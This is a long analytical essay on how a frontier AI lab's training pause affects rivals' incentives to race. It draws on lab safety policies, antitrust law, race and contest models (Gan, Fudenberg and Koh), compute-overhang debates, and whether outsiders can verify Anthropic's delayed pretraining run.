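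China might also choose to slow down because it too wants AI development to be safe. Lifland favours an American pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. His proposal therefore does not require China to follow, though it would gain much less time if China refused.

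### Safety policies that refer to competitors

A few companies have written down how their competitors' conduct affects their own, and Anthropic's policy is the most explicit. Version 3.4, in force since July, follows February's version 3.0, which dropped the company's old pledge. Under the current version, if Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

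Anthropic intends "highly capable" to mean roughly a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that probably results from automated research. The clause does not require a delay below that level, however far ahead the company is. It still allows one, and Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases the policy does not cover.

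A rival's pause can bring this commitment into force. Suppose a lead counts as significant from three months (the policy gives no figure), and Anthropic would reach the standard in month 6 and its only close rival in month 8. With a two-month lead, Anthropic has no duty to delay. If the rival announces a three-month pause, it will reach the standard in month 11, and Anthropic's lead will grow to five months. Anthropic must then delay until it can make the safety argument or until its lead falls below three months, just after month 8.

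The clause could delay the frontier by about two months, whereas without it the rival's pause would have caused no delay, because Anthropic would have arrived first anyway. But if a third lab expected to arrive in month 8.5, Anthropic's lead would be only two and a half months, and the duty would not apply.

Under the policy, Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay would last until Anthropic at least matches their precautions. A rival that used a pause to improve its safety could therefore help raise the standard Anthropic has to meet.

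These commitments depend on Anthropic's judgement of its own position. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic saw a perverse incentive in its old policy. Reaching a higher threshold could trigger a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. The new policy leaves a similar incentive, since a lab that wants to continue can conclude that its model falls just short of the standard or that its lead isn't significant.

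In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust the requirements of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for the most serious risks, if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to such risks.

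A careless release triggers this clause, and a competitor's pause makes one less likely for a time. The pause can therefore help keep OpenAI's existing requirements in place, but the clause doesn't oblige OpenAI to slow down in return. Other companies took this approach too. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, which covers policies from before Anthropic's rewrite, found that six companies considered how much risk their models added relative to competitors' models. In practice, this could lead them to lower their protections if a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones.

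### What antitrust law allows

American law allows a lab to match a rival's pause on its own, but an agreement between the two to pause may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. A joint promise to stop developing and releasing products could fall into that category. If each lab decides for itself, even under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.

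Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have made the best-developed proposal for coordinated pausing. Under their plan, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and the other labs, once notified, stop developing similar models. They resume after the danger has been investigated and reduced to an agreed level. Felstead thinks a voluntary version would be fairly safe and a formal agreement very risky. He thinks a version in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back the others' products.

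Commitments, notification and penalties for cheating would make a pause easier to trust, but they would also help a court establish that the labs had an agreement. Safety might not be an accepted defence, because the Supreme Court rejected it when an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A lab's lawyers would also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

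Some participants in the online debate suggested a private channel where chief executives could say they were open to discussing a pause. It would connect them only if at least two had done so. This would spare a worried executive from having to speak first, but any deal that followed would face the same legal problem.

A law requiring every lab to stop would largely remove the antitrust risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution, but unlikely soon. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the government could begin by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The government could later require minimum shares instead, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the companies publish. American rivals could not then fill the gap left by a paused lab without breaking the law, and none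 of them would have to trust the others to stop voluntarily.

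## How a rival's slowdown changes a lab's gain from speed

Training efforts are strategic substitutes if a competitor's pause raises a lab's gain from speed, and complements if it lowers that gain. In the Cournot market described earlier, rivals always replace part of the output that one firm withdraws. In race models, however, the same pause can make one rival speed up and another slow down.

### Races for a patent

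In 1979 the economist Glenn Loury published one of the first models of a patent race, in which firms spend money on research to reach an invention first. Later models describe how effort changes as firms pull ahead or fall behind. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap between them shrinks. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found much the same in a two-stage race, where both firms do more research if the follower catches up.

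In these models, the effect of a pause depends on which firm pauses. If the follower pauses, the leader's lead grows and it can reduce its effort, but if the leader pauses, the follower gets closer and both firms have a reason to increase theirs. If the leader is two months ahead and pauses for less than four months, the firms end up closer together than before, although they swap places if the pause lasts more than two. If the firms start level, a pause by either one opens a gap, and effort should fall.

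In some other patent-race models, even a small lead makes the follower give up at once. In that case, a pause by the leader could bring the follower back into the race.

Experiments only partly support the theory. In one by Kassab and Xie (2025), players invested most when they were level and least when they were behind. But in *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were still fairly close.

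Unlike a patent race, a race to build AI can endanger people. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and can improve their chances by skimping on safety. In this model, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Teams may also take less care when they know more about each other, which raises the risk.

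If a long pause takes one team out of such a race, the others have less reason to skimp on safety. The offset share would not capture this response, since a rival could use as much compute as before but more carefully.

### A prize and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a contest between labs that all share a danger. The model covers the "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to research and keeps that share for the whole period. Safety work gets 5% of compute, and customers get the rest.

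Each lab tries to maximise

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

The first factor is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe, and a catastrophe at any lab would wipe out the value of all the labs. This probability depends on H, the cumulative hazard, which is the total danger over the whole period. An H of 1.39, for example, means a 75% chance of catastrophe. With three labs, each lab's research contributes a third of H.

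The second factor reflects the cost of waiting. T is the number of months the lab takes to finish, and r is the rate at which future money loses value. Gan sets r at 0.25% a month.

The last factor is what the lab stands to own if all goes well. B is its value even if it loses the contest, Π is the extra prize for winning commercial leadership, and p is its chance of winning that prize:

p = e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all the labs)

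Economists call this a logit contest. κ measures how much it helps to arrive early. If κ is zero, the winner is random and speed makes no difference, and if κ is very large, the first lab to arrive is almost certain to win. Gan uses 0.075 a month, so each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's head start by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

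Suppose N labs are evenly matched and one does enough extra research to arrive a month earlier. It gains r from the shorter wait. It also improves its odds of winning the prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, Π/(Π + NB). The added danger offsets some or all of these gains.

Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay by every lab would reduce the cumulative hazard. Gan calls this the value of a month. A lab that moves alone changes the total by only V/N, so it stops speeding up when V/N equals its gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing condition:

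V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The first term on the right would be r if one body set the pace for everyone. It is N times as large because each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. The second term arises because a lab that gets ahead takes some of its rivals' chance of winning, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from this.

With three labs and π at one half, the first term is 0.75% a month and the second is 7.5%. Together they come to about 8.3%, so a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the same delay by every lab would cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that set one research share for all the labs to maximise their joint value, they would accept the delay at 0.25%, a cut of 0.0025.

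Racing labs put 50% of their compute into research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06% and finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

The racing figures are assumptions, though. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumes the 50% research share, and sets κ to the value at which labs would choose that share. So the model shows what would have to be true for labs to race this fast, but it is not independent evidence that they do.

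### When rivals speed up and when they slow down

When one lab slows down, the others' chances of winning the prize rise. This changes their gain from speed in two opposing ways.

If three evenly matched labs are competing for a prize three times as large as B and one nearly stops, each remaining lab's chance of winning rises from a third to a half. Speed also becomes more attractive. An extra month of it now adds 1.9 percentage points to that chance instead of 1.7, because a head start changes the odds most in an even contest between two labs.

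But each lab's expected value has also risen, from 2B to 2.5B, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, and a given improvement in its odds is a smaller proportional gain. Overall, the contest's reward for an extra month falls from 2.5% of the lab's expected value to 2.25%, and the lab slows down. If the prize were only half of B, the reward would rise slightly, from 0.71% to 0.75%, and the lab would speed up.

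For level labs and a small cut in one lab's research, Gan shows in an appendix that the others slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. The table gives these thresholds, along with the ones that the same payoff implies when a lab all but stops.

| Number of level labs | Rivals slow after a small cut if Π/B exceeds | Rivals slow after a near-total stop if Π/B exceeds |
|---|---|---|
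| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | 11 |

With two labs, the remaining one slows down whatever the size of the prize. It already had an even chance of leading, so its rival's slowdown gives it more to lose without making the contest closer. With five, the remaining labs slow down only if the prize is very large. At the threshold of 15, commercial leadership accounts for three quarters of the industry's value, compared with half at the threshold of 3. A small cut by one lab is therefore more likely to make the others speed up when five labs have similar chances of leading than when only two do.

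Gan's main case has three labs and a prize of exactly 3B, which is the boundary between rivals speeding up and slowing down, so a small cut produces no response. This result depends on the choice of prize, because the assumed research share determines only the product of κ and π, and many pairs of values would fit equally well. If the prize made up 40% of the industry's value instead of 50%, the same cut would make rivals speed up, and at 60% it would make them slow down. The formula is more useful than the main case because it shows what to measure to settle the dispute.

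The threshold also depends on the lab's own chance of winning the prize. If that chance is p, the threshold is (1 − 2p)/p². A lab with a 40% chance slows down if the prize is more than 1.25 times B, and a lab with an even chance or better slows down for any prize. But a lab with a 20% chance speeds up unless the prize is more than 15 times B, because it has less to protect and a competitor's slowdown gives it a realistic chance of winning.

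With a prize of 3B, the switch comes at a chance of one third. A pause by one leading lab could then make the other leader ease off while the laggards speed up, much as the patent-race models suggest. The offset share would depend on whether the other leader or the laggards had more compute to move.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

A large cut has a clearer effect than a small one. In Gan's main case, if one of the three labs reduces its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the other two go from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule at 0.06% would bring. The paper also reports milder cuts:

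| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all labs made the same cut | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Rivals slow down in all three cases, so the offset share is negative. If all research compute is counted and the labs are of equal size, the share is about −0.6 in the first row, −0.3 in the second and −0.2 in the third. These are large responses in favour of restraint, but they produce much less restraint than a rule that binds everyone.

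Most of the fall in risk would happen even if the rivals ignored the restrained lab. That lab's own research accounts for a third of the danger, and removing nearly all of that third would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 61%. The rivals' slowdown would lower it by another four points. The slowdown delays the frontier only a little, since at a research share of 35% the rivals finish in about 20 months instead of 18.

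The restrained lab arrives four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%. If all three labs voluntarily pledged to adopt the 0.06% share, Gan finds that each would gain by speeding up again, so the pledge would not hold.

The size of the rivals' response is sensitive to the paper's assumptions. When one lab nearly stops, the value of a month at which the others accept more delay falls only from 8.3% to about 7.5%. This small change moves their research share by 15 percentage points because, under those assumptions, V varies little between a share of 35% and one of 50%. If danger rises with speed in a different way, the same change in incentives could move the share much less.

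The payoff also leaves out customer revenue. In the model, a lab therefore loses no income when it speeds up by moving chips from serving customers to research, and new customers don't help it pay for more training later.

### A delay of six weeks

In these calculations the restrained lab holds back for the whole takeoff period, while the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks. The contest formula can still give an idea of what a short delay does to the odds. If one of three level labs arrives six weeks late, or about 1.4 months, its chance of the prize becomes

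e^(−0.075 × 1.4) / (e^(−0.075 × 1.4) + 2) ≈ 31%

The lab that delays loses a little over two percentage points from its original 33.3%, and each rival gains about one. With a prize of 3B, the delay reduces the lab's expected value by 3% to 4%. The lab would break even if the delay raised the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25% to 26%.

A six-week delay barely changes the incentives of level rivals. With a prize of 3B, the contest's reward for another month of speed stays at 2.5% of a rival's expected value. With a prize equal to B it rises from 1.25% to 1.26%, and with a prize of 10B it falls from 3.85% to 3.81%. Even where rivals should speed up under the sign condition, their added incentive is tiny, so the offset share should be close to 0.

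The 31% figure depends on a high estimate of the danger, a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan infers κ from how fast labs race despite the risk, so if the risk is lower, a smaller κ would explain the same speed. If Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe, κ is about 0.01 a month, and a six-week delay would lower the lab's chance only to 33.0%.

It also assumes that the lab arrives six weeks late. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If that is right, the chance would fall only to 33.2%, even with the higher κ.

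### Catching up after a pause

A lab that slows down does not fall behind in proportion. In Gan's model, halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival only from 18 months to 22.1. If progress were proportional to research compute, and compute did not grow, the lab would need 36 months. But Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress, so halving it is less damaging, and this alone brings the figure down to about 25.5 months. Compute also doubles every six months. The slower lab does more of its work in later months, when it has more chips, which accounts for the rest. For a research share of x per cent, the arrival month T satisfies

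2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)

The paper's equations can also describe a temporary pause. Suppose a lab does no capability research for six weeks and then returns to a 50% share, while its two rivals carry on.

| When the six weeks begin | Delay in arrival (months) | Chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 32.5% |
| Month 9 | 0.8 | 32.0% |
| Month 15 | 1.2 | 31.4% |

A lab that pauses early loses little time because it has few chips then compared with what it will have later, and the larger fleet soon makes up the lost work. A rival hoping to exploit an early pause would therefore gain a head start of only about two weeks. A late pause delays the lab by almost the full length of the pause.

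A lab loses least by pausing when the danger is lowest. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability range, which a lab at full speed crosses in the last three months. An early pause is still useful in the model because what the lab learns about safety during the pause also protects later systems.

How much a real lab could catch up after a pause is an old question in the debate over compute overhang, the ability to scale up training quickly once a restriction ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an undated essay from when GPT-4 was the usual point of comparison, describes two simple possibilities. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a lab that has paused jumps back to where it would have been. In the other, the lab resumes at its old rate and stays behind by the length of the pause. The essay places the truth somewhere between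 the two but doesn't specify where.

Under the first possibility, a lab that pauses keeps its lead and rivals gain nothing lasting, while under the second its lead shrinks with each day of the pause. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt a complete catch-up. A lab learns from each large run how to do the next one, so a very large run would go better if the lab had completed one a tenth of its size a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, researchers and useful data, and speed up research, so a lab that stops improving its models gets less of all these benefits. The model behind the table includes faster research from better AI but none of the other effects, so it probably overstates how easily a lab can catch up.

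AI Impacts argues that rapid progress is worst near the most dangerous capabilities, because time for safety work is most valuable then. If developers catch up after a pause with a burst of training, they may lose some of the time the pause gained, and at a worse moment.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, studies whether a gap between two rival economic blocs closes or keeps growing once it opens. The blocs can differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Imitation and the spread of knowledge tend to close the technology gap. In one of the report's examples, half of that gap closes in about five years if nothing else intervenes, which is far too slow to matter in an 18-month race.

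Other forces can widen it. If a bloc uses its AI more, it learns more and improves the technology, and better technology then encourages wider use. When hardware is plentiful and capital adjusts quickly, the gap grows if

β × ρ > λx × λz

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and λx and λz are the rates at which the technology and usage gaps would otherwise close. Suppose λx is 14% a year and λz is 20%, so λxλz is 0.028. If β is 0.1 and ρ is 0.2, βρ is 0.02, which is below λxλz, and the gap eventually closes. If β doubles to 0.2, βρ rises to 0.04 and even a small lead grows. A shortage of hardware doesn't necessarily help the follower, since the leader can spend its higher income on hardware and turn the shortage into a barrier.

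Sytsma's model suggests that a rival would gain most from another lab's pause if leads grow over time, because a few weeks of extra speed could then decide who dominates. In the contest model, this would mean a larger κ. If leads fade, the same few weeks would give only a temporary advantage. The model was not designed for such short pauses, and it assumes that AI can do everything human workers can and that nobody loses control of it.

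A lab that stops training but keeps serving customers is also in a better position than one that stops everything. It falls behind on technology, but it still learns from use and earns money for more hardware. Sytsma finds that when a rival pulls ahead, the follower gains much more from responding while the gap is small. A lab that comes out of a pause slightly behind would therefore have a strong reason to hurry.

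Gan also considers the extreme case in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about improving capabilities. No lab could then get ahead, and all of them would choose the slow pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish more slowly and less completely, so part of the incentive to race would remain.

### Fear of catastrophe and fear of missing out

In other recent models, rivals have further reasons to follow a competitor that slows down. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026),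 the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

That reason weakens if the others stop. According to UChicago Harris, the model implies that when one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This fits Gan's condition reasonably well, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that being first is enormously valuable, and rivals in the contest model also slow down when the prize is very large. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, speed and safety compete for the same resources, so a rival that slows down can also put more resources into safety.

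But the commitment has to be convincing. A rival that expects the pausing lab to resume in six weeks, or suspects that it is still training in secret, has much less reason to slow down. Gan notes that in a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

Rivals may also learn about the danger from each other's products. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first and perhaps release it later. The first firm to release gets a larger market share, but the other firm learns from that release whether such systems are safe.

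If private testing reveals more than watching a competitor's release, a release by one firm makes the other more eager to release too. Choi and colleagues describe some of the resulting races as driven by a fear of missing out. Under these conditions, a firm that holds back makes it easier for its competitor to hold back. But if private testing reveals little, firms may prefer to let someone else go first and learn from the result. When the firm they were waiting for holds back, they lose that information, and one of them may release its own system to find out.

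## Whether rivals can see a pause and would stop in return

A rival can respond to a pause only if it knows about it, and it has little reason to slow down in return unless it believes the pause is real. Detecting and verifying a pause are both difficult from outside, because a lab looks busy even during one. Rivals have to rely on what the lab says and on indirect signs.

### What outsiders can observe

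Company statements are the most direct source of information about a pause, but the company chooses when to make them. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. Anthropic did not announce the model until April. This was a delayed release, not a training pause, but it shows that a leading lab can hold back its best model for about two months before telling the public.

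Securities filings appear less often and deserve more weight, because a false statement in one can lead to legal action. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and owed fixed sums to several cloud suppliers. A supplier's filing can also reveal a customer's plans. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that SpaceX, not Anthropic, disclosed the price of the Colossus 1 lease, which is $1.25 billion a month for a 300-megawatt site. Documents also leak. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus while it was still confidential.

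A rival can learn from these sources how much compute a lab has, but very little about what the chips are doing. Data centres are large, take years to build and need a lot of electricity, so outsiders can estimate a lab's capacity well in advance. But capacity can grow during a pause. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting the last of its SpaceXAI capacity in December 2026, in the middle of its delay. Electricity use is also a poor guide to whether a lab has paused, since chips draw power whether they are used to train a model or to serve customers.

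Some rivals may see more than the public does, because they rent chips to the lab that pauses. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI. Both suppliers know how many chips they have delivered and might be able to tell from power and network use whether one huge job is running across a site. But their contracts may forbid them to use that information, and Anthropic could run the job on another supplier's chips.

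Published accounts show the split between training and customers only as a total for several months. If a lab spent six weeks serving customers with the fifth of its chips that a pretraining run would have used, the split for the half-year would change by less than five percentage points, and outsiders would learn of it months later. If the lab used those chips for experiments instead, the split would not change in accounts like Anthropic's, which put training, research and internal use in one category.

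A missing product is also ambiguous evidence of a pause. In 2024 Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus but did not release it that year. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes two explanations that circulated at the time. Bloomberg reported that the model's timetable had slipped, while the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had finished training it and was using it internally to improve a smaller model. A rival would have thought Anthropic was behind or ahead depending on which report it believed.

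### The disputed November date

Anthropic disclosed its delay in the risk factors of its S-1 on 26 October and again in Amodei's essay on 30 November. According to the S-1, as quoted by Tech Trenches, the company delayed pretraining a new base model by "more than a month" to better protect its weights from theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), which draws on Reuters, gives the same length and reason.

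The essay gave only the months, November and January, so the delay could vary widely in length. Moving a run from 20 November to 1 January would delay it by six weeks, and moving it from 1 November to 31 January would delay it by 13 weeks.

Tech Trenches objects that the only evidence of the plan or the delay comes from Anthropic's own documents. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to end the delay.

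The critic is right about the dates, but the S-1 is better evidence than the essay. He accepts that the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also filed the S-1 before the run was due to start, so it did not invent the delay afterwards to excuse a late run. A sceptical rival could still suspect that the run would have been late anyway, perhaps because Anthropic was waiting for the SpaceXAI chips due in December. No published source links the delay to the chips, but a rival can't rule out a link from outside.

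Rivals can be fairly confident that Anthropic postponed a run, but they can't tell how much training it gave up. That depends on what it would otherwise have done in November and December.

### Two firms and a shared danger

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and study what two firms would do without such an agreement.

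In the model, each firm improves its technology at a fixed speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk of this never falls as the leading technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears, and each keeps earning from the technology it has built.

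Assume for now that each firm sees at once when the other stops. Let t be the level that both have reached, π a firm's profit and λ(t) the rate at which disaster strikes. Neither firm goes beyond the first point at which

∂ log π(t, t) / ∂(own technology) ≤ λ(t)

The left side is the proportion by which a little more progress would raise the firm's profit if its rival stayed where it was. If another month of progress would raise all future profits by 3% and carries a 2% risk of disaster, continuing is worthwhile, but it stops being worthwhile once the monthly risk reaches 3%. The firm's discount rate doesn't affect this decision, because progress raises all future profits and disaster destroys all of them.

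Fudenberg and Koh prove this by reasoning backwards from the limit. If only one firm is still going when it reaches the limit, it stops, because the profit from more progress would no longer justify the risk. If both are still going and one stops, the other sees this and stops too, since it is now in the position of the lone firm. The firm that stopped first therefore does not fall behind, and the danger ends for both. Had it continued, it would have taken on more risk than the extra profit was worth, even on the favorable assumption that its rival made no further progress. Neither firm therefore passes the limit.

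A firm that sees a rival pause would still continue to the point where it would stop if it had no competitors, because until then the gains from progress outweigh the risks. On this account, a visible pause would lead other labs to stop only if they already thought their next step was about as dangerous as it was profitable.

Competition also does some harm even when everyone can see everything. In one of the paper's examples, firms divide a market according to whose technology is better. With one set of parameter values, a firm whose rival never started would stop after about 1.9 units of progress, while two firms at the same level could go on to about 3.5.

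### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh then add a detection lag, a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the lag, the firm that stopped loses ground to a rival that is still improving, and the danger continues. If the lag is long enough, stopping first is worse than continuing to race. Each firm then races because the other does, and disaster is eventually certain, although both would have preferred to stop together.

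The paper works through a case in which the danger is already high enough for both firms to want a joint stop at once. It does not specify the unit of time. If the unit is a year, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year (α = 0.5), its rival's progress lowers it by 25% a year (β = 0.25), and future money loses value at 10% a year (r = 0.1). The disaster rate λ is 1, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. Measured in years of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing for ever is worth 1.2, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.7.

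Endless racing can sustain itself only if the average lag is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (rα) = 0.75 / 0.05 = 15 years

At a disaster rate of 0.6, the answer is still seven years. These values violate one of the paper's conditions, that r should exceed α − β, but the danger is high enough for the formulas to give finite answers. The results suggest that a lag of weeks or months would not by itself keep two firms racing forever if each was sure the other would stop once stopping was worthwhile.

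Even a short lag can delay the stop, because each firm would rather stop second. The firm that holds out gains a technical lead during the lag, then stops once it hears that its rival has. With an average lag of about five weeks, stopping second is worth about 0.6 years of current profit more than stopping first. But each month in which both hold out costs each firm about the same amount. A firm that waits long therefore loses more than it could gain by stopping second, so the firms overshoot the limit by a period of roughly the same order as the lag. Fudenberg and Koh show that this holds more generally when news of a stop travels fast enough, provided that a racing rival keeps doing real damage and the danger does not grow without bound.

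### How sure firms must be of each other

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either rational, and stops when that is worthwhile, or of a type that always races. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational, which they called "trust" in an earlier version of the paper.

Rational firms can stop in two ways. They can both stop on the same date without waiting for proof, or one can go first and rely on the other to follow when it hears the news. The odds of rationality that each way requires are

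to stop together: (racing − unanswered stop) / (joint stop − waiting for proof)

to stop first: (racing − unanswered stop) / (answered stop − racing)

where each term is what that course is worth to the firm. With the values above and an average lag of two years, waiting for proof is worth 5.5 and an answered stop 3.2. Stopping together then requires odds of about 0.10, or a 9% chance that the rival is rational, and stopping first requires 0.21, or 17%.

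This gives three zones. Below 9%, both firms always race forever. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 17%, a firm is willing to stop first if its rival seems likely to hold out. The chance that two rational firms race forever is then at most the square of the required odds divided by the actual odds. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, this upper limit is about 4%.

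When firms learn sooner whether a rival has paused, a firm needs less trust to pause first, because the rival's response comes sooner. But a joint pause requires more trust, because a firm risks less by secretly continuing until it has proof that the others have stopped. Faster news can therefore make a joint pause unworkable before it makes pausing first worthwhile. The table shows this for firms that think each other 8% likely to be rational.

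| Average detection lag | Outcome |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Both may stop together, or both may race for ever |
| 7 months to 2.3 years | Both race for ever |
| Less than 7 months | Going first can pay, and a joint stop is possible again |

In this example, the harmful range lies far above any plausible lag between AI labs. With a six-week lag, a firm needs only about a 5% chance that its rival is rational to be willing to stop, and faster news can hardly lower that threshold. The threshold is so low because racing is nearly hopeless at a disaster rate of 1. At a rate of 0.6, it is at least 13%, however fast news travels. Labs that see less danger would need more confidence that their rival is rational, and if they see little enough danger, they would not want to stop at all.

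The AI race also has more than two firms. Anthropic said in June that it would slow down if the others did, but Tech Trenches dismissed the statement, arguing that one of them never will. If four rivals each have an 80% chance of being willing to stop, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four are willing is 41%. Anthropic's S-1 may not reassure rivals either. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic promises in it to accept outside evaluators but to slow down only if the whole industry does, and its business plan depends on AI improving AI.

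### Keeping to an agreed pace

Real labs can resume training whenever they like. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this by modeling two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed, and a disaster can happen only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means that the firms advance together at speed g.

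The outcome depends on the effective hazard h, the constant disaster rate at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. As before, α is the growth a firm gets from its own progress, and β is what it loses from its rival's progress.

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing cannot last.
- If h lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may pace or race.
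- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, and racing whatever happens is no longer a stable strategy.

The lower limit is the profit growth that two firms give up by pacing together, and the upper limit is what one firm gives up by slowing down alone. Between these limits, each firm is better off pacing if its rival paces and racing if its rival always races.

One of the paper's examples is close to a temporary pause by a leader. Safety advances at half speed, and a firm with a small lead slows to that pace until its rival catches up. If the rival then races on, the leader has to race again and has lost 1.5% of its value by slowing down. If the rival joins the slower pace, the leader ends up with about 7% more than it would have had from racing, by the same equations. Slowing down is therefore worth trying if the rival has at least a 17% chance of joining. RogerDearnaley's figures imply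 a much higher threshold of two thirds, mainly because he was considering a lab that stops for good, while the leader here loses little if its rival ignores the slowdown.

In the paper's next case, each firm's work is hidden until deployment. A firm that breaks the agreement can race unseen for the length of the lag, L, and build a lead of L(1 − g). If the lag is six weeks and a firm developing safely advances at half speed (g = 0.5), the cheater gains a lead equal to three weeks of full-speed work. Its rival can race in response but can't close the gap, because the cheater is now racing openly at the same speed.

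Pacing fails however short the lag when risk is low, and it can survive any lag when risk is high enough. In between, it survives up to a maximum lag, which Fudenberg and Koh define but do not put into weeks or years. The table applies their formula to values assumed here for illustration. A firm's own progress raises its profit at 30% a year, a rival's progress lowers it at 20%, money loses value at 15%, safety moves at half speed, and the disaster rate is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety.

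| Disaster rate per year when ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.2% | 10 weeks |
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 10% | Nearly 6 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

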